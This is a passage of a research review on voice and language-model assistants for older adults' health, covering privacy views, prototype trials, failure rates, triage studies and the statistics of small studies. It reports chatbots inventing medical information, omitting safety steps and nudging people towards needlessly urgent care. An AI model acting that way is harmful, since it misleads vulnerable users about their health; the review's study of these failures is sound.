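|---|---|---|
| Answers to a health questionnaire from the doctor | 0 | 5 |
| Questions the person has asked Alexa | 4 | 1 |
| Interests inferred from use | 4 | 0 |
| Times when the person used Alexa | 2 | 4 |

All five participants would send the health questionnaire to a doctor, but none would send it to Amazon. Yet four of them were content for Amazon to have the questions they asked Alexa. One of the four had asked Alexa how to heal a blister on his foot, so he had given Amazon health information too.

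Participants had little reason to notice the conflict, since they mostly thought of Amazon as a shop or a delivery service, and none connected its employees with the people who develop and monitor Alexa. They also did not know who could access their data. By default, Amazon saves what people say to Alexa in the account linked to the device, so a grandchild who set up the speaker and knows the password can listen to the recordings. One woman said she had nothing to hide but did not want her questions to make her seem "crazy". She liked Alexa partly because, unlike her family, it did not judge her.

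The card exercise may also have created some of the concern that participants expressed, since people asked to sort cards into "appropriate" and "inappropriate" will probably put something in the second pile. Answers changed when the interviewer added a condition, and two participants became willing to share their times of device or app use once they heard that this might improve the product. One participant called the exercise "worse than going to school". If an hour of guided discussion is this tiring, few people will work out their preferences alone from a settings menu. Cuadra and colleagues conclude that devices should meet people's privacy expectations by default.

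### Hopes for a health assistant

Some researchers ask people about an assistant that does not exist yet, to avoid the limits of existing devices. In *A Question of Access*, Nallam and colleagues (2020) showed a prototype to ten residents of subsidised housing, aged 60 to 76, with household incomes under $20,000 a year. The prototype was a cardboard box with a Bluetooth speaker inside. Participants read their lines from a script about a fictional patient, and a researcher at a computer triggered the replies.

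All ten participants thought an assistant like this could help them research illnesses or medicines. One woman, blind in one eye, said her eyes tired when she searched online. Another participant wanted help deciding whether a symptom justified seeing a doctor, and several disliked paying for a visit that might be unnecessary. Help with that decision is a strong reason to want such a device, but relying on an inaccurate one for it would be dangerous.

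Participants gave these opinions about a device that could not mishear anyone or fail to answer. The study also lost its most doubtful participants, as four of the fourteen residents who joined dropped out because they thought the assistant might be hard to learn. Those who stayed still preferred a health professional's advice to any online source, much like the older adults in Brewer's survey. Half suggested a separate device for health instead of a commercial one like the Echo, to keep their data confidential. One feared that leaked records could prevent him from getting life insurance. Others worried about losing their internet connection, a practical problem for people who sometimes used restaurant Wi-Fi to save money.

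For *Exploring Expectations, Ethical Dimensions, and Values for Voice-Enabled AI Assistants*, Singh and Martin-Hammond (2026) held eight workshops in early 2024 with three older adults who received care from family or friends and six people who provided such care. The carers wanted an assistant that could list the equipment a patient needs at home and say who pays for it, or suggest why someone is awake all night. One carer, who had looked after her mother, remembered mornings that began with a list of demands. She imagined her mother giving the list to the assistant instead, so that the two of them could say good morning first.

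The carers' wishes sometimes conflicted with those of the people they might care for. Carers wanted help persuading older people to accept medicines and other care, and one imagined the actor Harrison Ford telling them it was all right to wear incontinence pads. An older participant wanted a "kill switch" for an assistant that went too far. The workshops had only nine participants, too few to show how common either view is. But a company that designs an assistant for both a carer and the person they care for will have to decide whose instructions the assistant follows.

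Both groups worried about wrong answers. One older participant had read that AI makes things up when it cannot find a real answer. Others wanted to understand how the system worked before trusting it, and so did the 23 older adults living alone in the Georgia Tech interviews. One carer wanted to know where each answer came from, but did not want the source forced on her. Another said she would want to check much of the information, but in a crisis "you just want the help", and she would check it later.

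## Trials of assistants built on large language models

Some researchers have built assistants much like the ones these workshop participants imagined and tried them with older adults. They usually write an Alexa add-on, which Amazon calls a skill. Alexa turns the person's speech into text, the skill sends the text to a language model, and Alexa reads out the reply. The speaker is sold commercially, but the assistant running on it is not. Amazon's software still detects the wake word, decides when the person has finished speaking and recognises the words, so these trials are a good test of which failures remain when a language model is added.

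Mahmood and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University ran two of the trials. In a month-long home study, they added a ChatGPT skill to ordinary Alexa speakers halfway through. In a separate project, they used GPT-4 to build a health assistant. Zubatiy and colleagues have begun installing their assistant, Robin, in an assisted-living community. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (Viranda, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, in which 80 older adults talked to an assistant called ARC on their tablets rather than through Alexa.

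| Trial | Language model | Device | People | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT skill | GPT-3.5 | Echo Dot | 15 homes, of which 4 used it | Last 2 of 4 weeks |
| Health assistant, final test | GPT-4 | Echo Dot | 5 | One session of about an hour |
| Robin | Hosted by the university | Echo Dot | No number given | Still running |
| ARC | GPT-4o Realtime | Tablet | 80 | 3 days |

No team designed its trial for people with dementia or impaired speech, who had some of the worst trouble with the older assistants. Viranda and colleagues hope eventually to help people with mild cognitive impairment, but chose to test the system for faults with a broader group first.

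### A month of errors, stage by stage

The home study shows how much a language model would have to fix. Mahmood and colleagues put Echo Dots in 15 homes, where 19 people lived, and classified the failures using recordings and Alexa's logs. Of 2,552 exchanges, 632 (25%) failed. The weekly failure rate stayed between 20% and 30%, so a month of practice made little difference. The last column of the table is an inference from how the two kinds of assistant work.

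| What went wrong | Errors | Share | Would a language model help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa heard correctly but misjudged what the person wanted | 204 | 32% | Usually |
| Alexa heard correctly but said it could not help | 130 | 21% | Often, if the request was a question |
| Alexa did not listen or did not respond | 126 | 20% | No |
| Wrong wake word, or Alexa woke by mistake | 64 | 10% | No |
| Request unfinished, cut off or only partly heard | 53 | 8% | Only by asking for the rest |
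| Wrong transcript | 40 | 6% | Sometimes, from context |
| Unexplained system fault | 15 | 2% | No |

If a language model removed all 334 errors in the first two rows and added no new ones, the failure rate would fall from 25% to about 12%. It might fall further, because some of the other errors happened when people retried a failed request. But a language model cannot add functions that the device lacks. For example, eight of ten requests for television channels failed, and a language model would not connect the speaker to the television.

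Reminders were hard to silence because the assistant required specific commands. In 69 cases, an attempt to stop a ringing reminder failed, often when the person used a natural phrase such as "Thank you" or "I got it". One woman told Alexa that she had taken her medicine, and it replied that it didn't know that. She repeated herself, tried "Cancel medicine", and finally stopped the ringing with "Cancel the alert". A language model would easily interpret her first sentence.

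The speakers cut people off less often than one might expect from the studies in Chicago, Detroit and New York. But when the researchers installed the speakers, they turned on two settings, one that gives people longer to finish speaking and one that accepts follow-up questions without the wake word. A buyer who does not know about these settings would probably be interrupted more often.

Alexa failed on 24 of 43 health questions (56%), compared with 29% of questions about entertainment. (The paper's text gives 52% for health, apparently from the table's row for questions about Alexa itself.) One man asked what kind of cancer the artificial sweetener aspartame causes, according to recent literature from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Alexa told him that changes to DNA cause cancer. A language model would interpret the question correctly, but a good answer would also have to correct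 its premise, since the FDA does not accept that aspartame causes cancer. The researchers' list of errors has no category for answers that are relevant but false, so some of the 19 health answers counted as successes may have been wrong.

### Sixty-four exchanges with ChatGPT

At the start of the third week, the researchers installed the ChatGPT skill remotely, sent instructions with sample conversations and demonstrated it by phone. Only four of the 15 households used it, mostly on or near the first day. People had to open the skill before they could ask it anything, and one man called this "too complicated, too cumbersome". He also found the idea of an artificial conversation "repugnant", so easier access might not have persuaded him to use it.

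The four households had 64 exchanges with the skill, and 44 (69%) succeeded. Ordinary Alexa had succeeded with 57% of questions, but with so few households, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two percentages also measure different things, because many of the 64 exchanges were remarks such as "Okay, thank you" rather than questions. The paper lists only 23 questions put to the skill, seven of them about health.

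Of the 20 failures, 14 were faults in hearing, transcribing or processing what people said, and five happened when people tried to end the conversation. In the remaining one, the skill could not fulfil the request, and the person did not try again. The researchers do not report any case in which ChatGPT misunderstood a health question.

One 73-year-old woman told the skill that she had trouble falling asleep and that her medicine didn't help, then asked what she should use. The Google Home had trouble in Chicago and Detroit with requests like this, which give the background before the question. The skill suggested a bedtime routine and a dark, quiet room. When she asked why the room should be dark, Alexa cut her off mid-sentence. She repeated the question and eventually got a clear explanation of how darkness affects the hormone melatonin. She then needed three attempts to end the conversation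 because the skill did not recognise "nothing else, thank you".

The language model performed well here, and most of the problems came from the software around it. But the published exchange, which is abridged, includes no question about which medicine she was taking. A pharmacist would probably have asked, in case she was taking it at the wrong time or was about to add something unsafe.

The skill was also slow, and apparently filled the delay with small talk. It asked a woman who wanted to boil eggs how she liked to unwind, and gave her the instructions after she answered. Current products should respond faster and do not require people to open a separate skill, so low use of this prototype is weak evidence that older people would ignore Alexa+.

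### A health assistant that knows the prescriptions

To develop the health assistant, Mahmood and colleagues interviewed 21 older people in 17 home visits, built a prototype, tried it in workshops with ten people, revised it, and tested the revised version with five people at home. In the interviews, people said their main difficulties were understanding their own health information and keeping up with medicines and appointments.

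The researchers based the assistant on the after-visit summary, a document American clinics commonly give patients containing their diagnoses, prescriptions and the doctor's advice. The assistant explains the summary one topic at a time and takes questions. Then it asks about the person's daily routine and suggests reminders, grouping tablets taken at the same time. If someone wants a reminder at a time that conflicts with the doctor's instructions, it warns them but lets them decide. An assistant with this information could work out which tablets a person means by "my blood pressure pills".

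Participants found it hard to follow a talkative assistant by ear. The first version sometimes asked a question and then explained it, so people started answering while it was still speaking. One woman with an irregular routine was overwhelmed when it asked about her mealtimes on early and late days in the same question. Two Mandarin speakers sometimes did not understand it and needed more time to translate their answers. The researchers changed the model's instructions so that it asked one question at a time and added nothing afterwards. The change was easy to make, but they had to watch older people use the assistant to discover that it was needed.

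In the final test, the five participants asked 14 questions. The assistant answered 13 and did not detect the other. It created reminders for 29 of the 30 medicines that participants took regularly. The one it missed belonged to the woman with the most medicines, 15. She also gave the assistant the lowest usability score, 62.5 out of 100, saying that she did not currently need reminders. The average score was 85, and scores above 70 count as good. Three of the five participants had helped with earlier stages of the project, which may have made them more generous or better prepared.

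The researchers measured whether the assistant answered but did not assess whether a pharmacist would have agreed with its answers. They also simulated the clinic's document by having a language model summarize the conditions and medicines that participants listed on a form. Participants therefore did not have to photograph a real document, which one said she would need a "crash course" to do. The assistant is meant to help people with poor sight and little computer experience, but they would have to use a camera and a web page to get started.

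The same woman asked how she could use the assistant again later. It replied, "Feel free to reach out at any time. I am here," but did not tell her what phrase to say to the speaker, which was what she needed to know. A command-based assistant might have said that it could not help, and she would at least have known to ask someone else.

In the workshops, three people thought the assistant could give quick medical advice when they could not reach a doctor. One imagined taking the wrong medicine by accident and being told "not to worry". Such reassurance could save a frightened person a phone call, but if it were wrong, it could stop them from getting urgent help. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge that language models can invent medical information and call for better safeguards, but their trial was not designed to measure how often this happens.

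### Eighty people and six conversations

Most participants in the ARC trial had six sessions over three days, covering mood, everyday memory, exercise, memory techniques, social life and their past. The 473 sessions analysed lasted six minutes on average. This shows that many older adults can hold a sustained spoken conversation with a language model, which the earlier trials were too small to establish.

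ARC waited for three seconds of silence before replying, to allow for older people's longer pauses. It gave about ten replies per session, so the wait added roughly half a minute to a six-minute conversation. That seems a small delay to accept for fewer interruptions, but the trial did not compare it with a shorter wait. Because people used a tablet, the trial also provides little evidence about wake words or about hearing a speaker from across a room.

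Participants were aged 65 to 80 and came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid studies. Although about 89% had already used a chatbot built on a language model, participants rated ARC's ease of use between 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5, only slightly above neutral. The paper calls the ratings favourable, which better describes those for usefulness (3.6 to 3.9). The results exclude 18 of the 98 people who enrolled, mostly because they dropped out or missed a session. People who found ARC hard to use may be overrepresented among those excluded.

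ARC provides no evidence about the accuracy of health answers because the researchers instructed it to treat requests for medical advice as a safety matter, state its limits and return to the topic of the session. However, they found two problems that could affect health advice.

One concerns personal information. ARC received a profile of each participant's health, habits and goals, and participants felt that it tailored the conversation to them. On average, they rated its tailoring to their health 3.97 out of 5. Viranda and colleagues then tested this by converting ARC's replies and the profiles into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that similar texts have similar lists. They compared how close each person's conversation was to that person's own profile and to other people's profiles on the same subject:

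*d* = (average similarity to own profile − average similarity to others' profiles) / average standard deviation = 0.08

Researchers usually call a value of 0.2 small, so ARC's replies were barely closer to the person's own profile. The measure would miss some kinds of tailoring, such as speaking more simply. But the result suggests that people can feel an assistant has considered their circumstances when it has mostly given standard advice. Someone who once mentioned taking warfarin might reasonably assume the assistant remembers this when they ask about ginseng. If it doesn't, they may trust the answer more than they should.

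ARC also left out some of the steps that each session was supposed to include. These came from established treatments and included discussing a person's reasons for change and making a plan. ARC delivered over 90% of them in the check-ins on mood and memory, but only 59% in the sessions on social life and 54% in those on exercise. It also strayed from the plan more often as the exercise sessions went on, from 3% of its replies at the start to 38% about two-thirds through. These figures are approximate because another language model did most of the coding, and the independent human check covered only 12 conversations.

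The conversations were coherent, so participants had little reason to notice the missing steps. Medical advice can fail in the same way. An answer about garlic could contain only correct statements but omit the warning about concentrated supplements.

### An assistant that speaks first

Robin starts a conversation twice a day, at times the resident chooses, so the resident doesn't need a wake word for these check-ins. It gives the weather, the community's activities and any reminders. During set-up, one participant asked, "Do I have to do anything or will it just work?" The check-ins can still help a resident who forgets what to say to a speaker, provided they are in the room and can hear it.

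Zubatiy and colleagues run Robin's language model on university servers that meet US rules for health data. Residents can therefore tell Robin about themselves, which participants in the team's earlier Google Home studies could not do. Some conversations with Robin last more than five minutes and include dozens of turns, while those with Google Home were typically a single command.

The team has not yet reported how many people use Robin or how often it fails, so these are early impressions. A retired English teacher compared Robin's discussion of a book to that of a student who had used SparkNotes, a series of study guides. She could tell the discussion was shallow because she knew the book. Few people know their medicines that well, so they may not notice when an answer about them is shallow.

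### What people can buy

None of the four trials tested Alexa+, Gemini for Home or Siri AI, though Alexa+ works on the same small speakers as three of the prototypes. Hively (2026), in *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*, reports that Prime members can use Alexa+ on Echo Dots as well as on screens. The commercial assistants are easier to access than a separate skill and probably run on better models, since even ARC, described in a November 2026 paper, used a model from December 2024. However, researchers wrote the instructions for ARC and the health assistant with older listeners in mind, and they demonstrated the health assistant and the ChatGPT skill to participants.

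Amazon also has a separate health assistant, Health AI. The Next Web's *Amazon's Health AI is now open to all US customers* (2026) reports that since March, people have been able to use it on Amazon's website and in its shopping app without a membership in Prime or One Medical, Amazon's chain of clinics. According to Healthcare Dive, Amazon says that if someone asks about a new supplement, the assistant checks their prescriptions, recent lab tests and health conditions, and sends complex interactions to a clinician.

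Answering the question about garlic and blood pressure pills requires this kind of check, but Health AI can make it only if it has the person's records, and it can also answer general questions without them. People use Health AI through a website or an app, the kinds of screens that speech was supposed to help them avoid. Alexa+ may not make the same checks when someone asks the question through an Echo.

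Amazon tells users that the health assistant is no substitute for professional advice and that they should call 911 in an emergency. Healthcare Dive reports that a label on each conversation also warns that the assistant sometimes makes mistakes. A spoken warning would reach people who cannot see the label, but some participants in the 2021 experiment by Bickmore's team expected to ignore a warning they heard every time.

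ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. It said chatbots had suggested incorrect diagnoses and invented body parts, according to Healthcare Dive.

Apple and OpenEvidence, a company that makes AI for clinicians, will study the quality of AI health answers and what leads people to trust them, according to *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026). Apple could use the results in its products. Trust and quality need to be studied together, because an assistant that gained more trust without giving better answers would be more dangerous.

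### Which older findings still apply

Results from 2018 to 2022 remain a reasonable guide to the command-based assistants that many homes still have. Whether they also apply to assistants built on large language models depends on which stage of the exchange each study measured.

| Older finding | Does it apply to language-model assistants? |
|---|---|
| Alexa answered 42% of questions about remedies and medicines in Auckland | No. Researchers should repeat the test and grade each answer for correctness |
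| Phrasing caused 41% of errors at an Italian day centre | Probably much too high now |
| Timing caused another 41% of errors there | Probably still a problem, at least for the first request |
| Most participants in Chicago and Detroit had trouble waking the device | Yes, though some devices now need the wake word less often |
| Recognisers got about half the words wrong, or more, in severe dysarthria | Yes. Tests in 2025 had similar results, even with language models that accept sound |
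| After using an assistant in Boston, 29% of the actions people named could have caused harm | The rate is out of date, but people can still leave out important facts |
| People asked few health questions at home | Uncertain, because poor answers may have discouraged them |

The Boston experiment is the most important to repeat. In 2018, most tasks ended without an action, which limited how many people could act on bad advice. An assistant that nearly always answers removes that limit. Suppose people now named an action in 95% of tasks, and only 13% of those actions were potentially harmful, less than half the 2018 share. About 12% of all tasks would still end in a potentially harmful action, the same as in 2018.

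A new version of the study should include people over 75, have participants use speakers sold today, and give a comparison group the same problems to solve with a web search or a pharmacist's phone number. It should also record whether the assistant asks about other medicines before answering, which command-based assistants could not do.

Findings about the household should remain relevant longer than findings about the software, because a language model does not make a speaker easier to hear over an air conditioner or keep it from frightening a user's wife. A language model may reduce the work of setting up reminders, as the health assistant did in its single session, but someone still has to tell it when a doctor changes the prescription.

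## Why laboratory accuracy and everyday use differ

A spoken health question helps someone only if every step goes right, from waking the device to using the answer correctly. The chance of a useful outcome is therefore a product of six conditional probabilities:

P(useful) = P(woken) × P(heard to the end | woken) × P(understood | heard to the end) × P(answered | understood) × P(correct | answered) × P(used correctly | correct)

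The vertical bar means "given", so each probability counts only the questions that got through the earlier stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every stage works 90% of the time:

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

If a question must pass through six stages, and each stage independently works 90% of the time, only about half of questions end well. An audit that graded only the answers would still give a score of 90%. Making every answer correct would raise the share of questions that end well only to 59%. For that share to reach 90%, every stage would have to work about 98% of the time.

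People can try again when they notice a failure. Suppose they notice every failure in the first four stages, because the device stays silent, interrupts or says it cannot help. One attempt gets through those stages 66% of the time, and up to three independent attempts get through 96% of the time. This raises the success rate across all six stages from 53% to 78%. More retries could never raise it above 81% in this example, because a person who believes a wrong answer has no reason to ask again. Retrying also increases wrong answers from about 7% of questions to 10%, since more questions get an answer.

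If half of the people give up after each failure, the total falls from 78% to 64%. If past failures also stop people from asking a quarter of their questions, it falls to 48%, which is lower than if people tried every question once. Retries also help less than this calculation suggests, because real attempts are not independent.

### Why published figures do not multiply

The formula cannot be filled in with results from different studies. In Masina's laboratory, 58.5% of attempts succeeded, and in Auckland, Alexa answered 42% of the questions about remedies. Multiplying the two gives 25%, but this figure is meaningless because both rates already include failures to understand the request, so some failures are counted twice. The studies also tested different tasks on different devices, with lamp commands given to a Google Home and questions about medicines put to an Amazon device.

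Success rates for separate stages would still be misleading if users who succeeded at one stage were more likely to succeed at another. Suppose half of the users have strong voices and always succeed at both waking the device and being understood, while the other half have weak voices and succeed 60% of the time at each. The average success rate is 80% at each stage, and multiplying these gives 64% overall. The true overall rate is 68%, the average of 100% for users with strong voices and 36% for those with weak ones. Both 64% and 68% are well above the 36% that a user with a weak voice can expect.

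The questions that reach each stage also differ. If a recogniser often fails on the names of medicines, many of the hardest questions never reach the answering stage. The answers to the remaining questions may then look better than they would in an audit that used every question.

A sound estimate would follow the same people's questions through all six stages, but most study designs cover only some of them.

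| Design | What it usually records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Answer audit | Whether the assistant answered, and how well | The intended users, their own wording, what they would do next |
| Speech recognition test | The transcript | Waking, timing and usually the answer |
| Observed session | Requests, replies and sometimes what people say they would do | Home conditions and what people really do |
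| Home deployment with the company's logs | The device's transcript of each request | Usually the replies, and requests that never woke the device |
| Home deployment with audio recorders | Requests and replies | What people did with the answer |
| Surveys, reviews and interviews | What users noticed and remember | The questions and answers themselves |

The Boston experiment by Bickmore's team comes closest to covering the whole process, from a user's question to what the user does with the answer, but it took place in a laboratory and recorded what participants intended to do, not what they did. Zubatiy and colleagues point out that when an assistant speaks first and the user stays silent, researchers cannot tell from the log whether the user heard the message.

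### The gap between a model and the person using it

Bean and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised study of 1,298 members of the public. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) reports that the language models identified the correct condition in 94.9% of scenarios when tested alone, while participants using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases.

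Participants typed their messages, so they did not have to wake a device and there were no speech recognition errors. The loss of about 60 percentage points must have come from what people told the models, how the models replied, and how people interpreted the replies. The figure does not apply directly to older people using smart speakers, because the participants came from the general public. Speaking takes less effort than typing, so people might give more detail aloud, but they would also have to remember the answer.

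Hua and colleagues tested how models respond when a patient's opening message leaves out information. They wrote four cases with vague opening messages, such as "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning", and in July 2026 gave them to one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply already gave home-care advice. In the vomiting case, none of the models' first replies asked about long-term illness or regular medicines, although the patient was a diabetic who had skipped insulin.

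A short instruction to ask questions first reduced the number of these conversations from 9 to 0. Even with this instruction, only one of the three models asked about illness or medicines in its first reply to the vomiting patient. Four cases are too few to estimate how often this happens in real use.

The problem could be worse when the reply is spoken. Hua and colleagues also print a ChatGPT reply to the vomiting message that does ask about major medical conditions, but only after about 230 words of information and advice. At 150 words a minute, a voice assistant would take about a minute and a half to reach its first question. A voice product would probably give a shorter reply, but a person who feels sick may stop listening to that too.

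Good advice does not always improve a decision. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave each of 600 people in Germany a description that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor and self-care, then chose again after reading advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. The share of correct decisions rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but hardly changed with ChatGPT (54.8% to 54.2%).

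ChatGPT mostly made people more cautious, as 13% chose more urgent care and 4% chose less urgent care. For problems that people could safely treat themselves, correct decisions fell from 16% to 8%. Unnecessary caution is usually safer than false reassurance, but it can mean a difficult trip for someone who needs help to leave the house.

The participants averaged about 31 years old and read a saved reply instead of having a conversation, so they could not leave out a symptom or ask a follow-up question. The paper also reports how often people followed right and wrong advice, but those counts contradict its other results. It lists 170 people in the Ada group who were wrong at first and then received correct advice, but a starting accuracy of 53.2% means that only 141 were wrong at first.

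Tests of language models alone suggest some benefit. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025), a review of 19 studies, found that language models made 57.8% to 76.0% of decisions about symptoms correctly, compared with 47.3% to 62.4% for lay people. Newer models may do better, but people still have to describe the problem and decide whether to accept the advice.

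### What changes at home

Laboratory participants usually get a demonstration and often the exact words to say. At home, users have to remember the commands, and a television or air conditioner may be running. Even a home study with plenty of coaching can have problems. *Using Smart Displays to Implement an eHealth System for Older Adults* (Landucci, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month trial in which 269 people aged 60 and over, all with chronic pain and several other conditions, received a Google smart speaker with a screen, a touchscreen laptop or neither. Both devices ran ElderTree, a programme of pain lessons, discussions and health information.

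Staff trained everyone who received a device. Because people with the smart speaker sometimes forgot the commands, staff also gave them printed "cheat sheets" and put a sticker with the opening phrase on the front of the speaker. The dictation function handled one sentence at a time and made errors that were hard to correct. One participant said the device lost its internet connection every time. People used ElderTree on fewer days with the speaker than with the laptop, averaging 19 versus 28 days in the first four months and 10 versus 17 in the next four.

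The speaker version lacked the written parts of the health library, so this was not a clean comparison of speech with typing. Some participants also had good reasons to prefer speech. One, who had the worst pain in the hands, liked giving commands by voice.

Motivation can make everyday results better or worse than laboratory results. A person with a real symptom has more reason to persist than a volunteer with an invented one, but may feel too ill to try. One of Landucci's participants had bronchitis and did not use the speaker for several weeks.

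Home results can also be better than laboratory ones. People can practise for months, move closer to the speaker and turn off the television. They ask about their own medicines, whereas participants in the Boston study had to remember the details of somebody else's. They also learn which requests fail and stop making them, which raises the logged success rate even if those requests mattered most.

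Relatives can reword a failed question or notice an absurd answer, though their help is not always reliable. Hua and colleagues cite an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which family or friends played down a patient's symptoms. In borderline cases, this shifted the recommendations, mostly towards less urgent care.

The people who take part differ too. Volunteers for a laboratory study have to be well enough to travel, and those for a home study have to accept a microphone in the house. In a Korean study of older adults, *Can healthcare apps and smart speakers improve the health behavior and depression*, those who agreed to have a smart speaker formed one group, and those who declined formed the control group. Any difference between the groups could therefore reflect the kind of person who accepts a speaker. Landucci and colleagues report that only one of the six health behaviours improved more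 in the group with speakers.

Education and health knowledge may also matter. *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026) used simulated patients to test a chatbot for choosing antidepressants. The chatbot's top match for a medical concept was correct 81.9% of the time for simulated patients with good health literacy and 47.6% for those with limited health literacy. Simulated patients are a rough substitute for real ones, but the gap is large enough to doubt that results from well-educated volunteers apply to everyone else.

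A brief search found no study in which the same people asked the same health questions both in a laboratory and at home, so it is unclear how large the overall difference is or which setting usually gives better results.

### What seven people or fifty questions can show

If none of seven participants comes to harm, the device may still be dangerous. Suppose the true chance of harm is *p* for each person. The chance that all *n* people escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably possible, an upper 95% bound:

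*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a study of seven people finds no harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 35%, at 95% confidence. With 30 people the upper limit is about 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 people with no harm. These figures assume that researchers would have noticed any harm, which they can't do from home logs that omit the assistant's answers.

Small studies are much better at showing that a problem exists than at showing how common it is. If a device cuts off one participant in the middle of a question, that proves it can happen but doesn't show how often.

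For results between the extremes, a good choice is the Wilson interval. With an observed share *p̂* from *n* questions, and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Alexa answered 21 of 50 questions in Auckland, which gives an interval of about 29% to 56%. The simpler textbook formula gives nearly the same result here, but it fails badly when the observed proportion is close to 0% or 100%. For no harms among seven people, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, even though seven people are too few to rule out harm.

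Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the textbook method for calculating confidence intervals on simulated data. With 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals instead. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also uses Wilson intervals for small sets of yes-or-no results.

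Related questions increase the uncertainty. The 50 Auckland questions covered ten remedies, with five questions on each, and an assistant that has a page about garlic may answer several of the garlic questions. A rough correction divides the number of questions by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of questions in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results in the same group. With five questions per remedy and an invented correlation of 0.3, the 50 questions provide about as much information as 23 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 24% to 62%.

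Even this range may be too narrow, because Alexa's results depended heavily on the type of question. An audit limited to pairings with medicines other than warfarin might have given a figure near zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for related questions is also unreliable in small tests. The same caution applies to home studies, where dozens of health questions may come from a few people.

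### What reviews find

Studies this small are normal in the field. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (An, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 78 studies of voice assistants, chatbots, robots and on-screen characters. The studies had 3 to 301 older participants, with an average of 39, and 65 of the studies had fewer than 50. Of the 36 studies that reported effects on health, 26 found a benefit, 8 found no clear effect and 2 found harm.

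The 26 favourable results are weaker evidence than they seem, since small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Only five of the studies that reported effects followed people for more than two months. In one of the longer studies, a conversational coach got older people to walk more at first, but the effect was no longer significant after a year.

*Smart Speakers for Health and Well-Being of Older Adults* (Dino, Leinbach and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 studies of smart speakers alone. The most common size was 11 to 20 participants, and 15 of the studies mainly involved healthy older adults. Some had no control group or standard measure of outcomes. Eight still got full marks for quality, probably because the checklist is a measure of how well researchers carried out their chosen method. A careful study of a dozen people can meet that standard without showing that a device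 improves health.

The review also reports that 55% of participants used the speakers to look for health information. McCloud and colleagues found the same percentage among 38 people in Georgia, so the review's figure may be that one study's result rather than an average for the field.

Many studies did not try to measure health. *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation of Older Adults Through Voice Assistants* (Marziali, Franceschetti and colleagues, 2024) covers 16 articles, most of which focused on whether people could use the assistants and liked them. They included another review, a plan for a future study and a conference talk on a project's aims, none of which could show that an assistant reduced loneliness. Landucci and colleagues describe a 2024 review of 22 studies of older adults living in the community. These studies had 284 participants in total, about 13 per study, and none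 examined quality of life or other health outcomes.

Landucci's trial had almost as many participants as those 22 studies combined. It found no significant difference in how much pain interfered with daily life, or in psychosocial quality of life, between the speaker and laptop groups or between people with and without a device. This is reasonable evidence against a large benefit from that programme, but the trial provides little evidence about spoken answers to health questions, which it did not test.

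A smaller trial that Landucci and colleagues cite had a better result. Its 34 participants had type 2 diabetes and an average age of 55. One group reported their readings to a smart speaker and received insulin doses calculated by AI. They reached the best dose in fewer days than the other group, whom the speaker only prompted to keep a log. Both groups used a speaker, so the benefit came from the dosing advice, which a text message might have delivered just as well.

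Rigorous trials can also take so long that the product changes before the results are published. Landucci's team chose its speaker in 2020. In June 2023, Google withdrew the function that ElderTree needed, which cut the trial short for eight people. The results appeared in November 2025.

Research on medical language models has a similar problem. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 papers and found that only 2.5% used a randomised, controlled or prospective design. The median randomised trial tested a model released 21 months before the trial's publication. The delay came mainly from researchers choosing discontinued models, since trials of models still in development were no further behind than other kinds of study. However, there were only 22 such trials. Half of the randomised trials that named a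 model did not specify the version tested, so nobody can repeat them exactly.

Landucci's team has since run a larger trial that again compared a smart display with a laptop, using a programme to keep older people with several chronic conditions physically active. According to *Comparison of Smart Display Versus Laptop Platforms for an eHealth Intervention*, the trial enrolled 387 people, and data collection was due to end in November 2025. A brief search found no published results.
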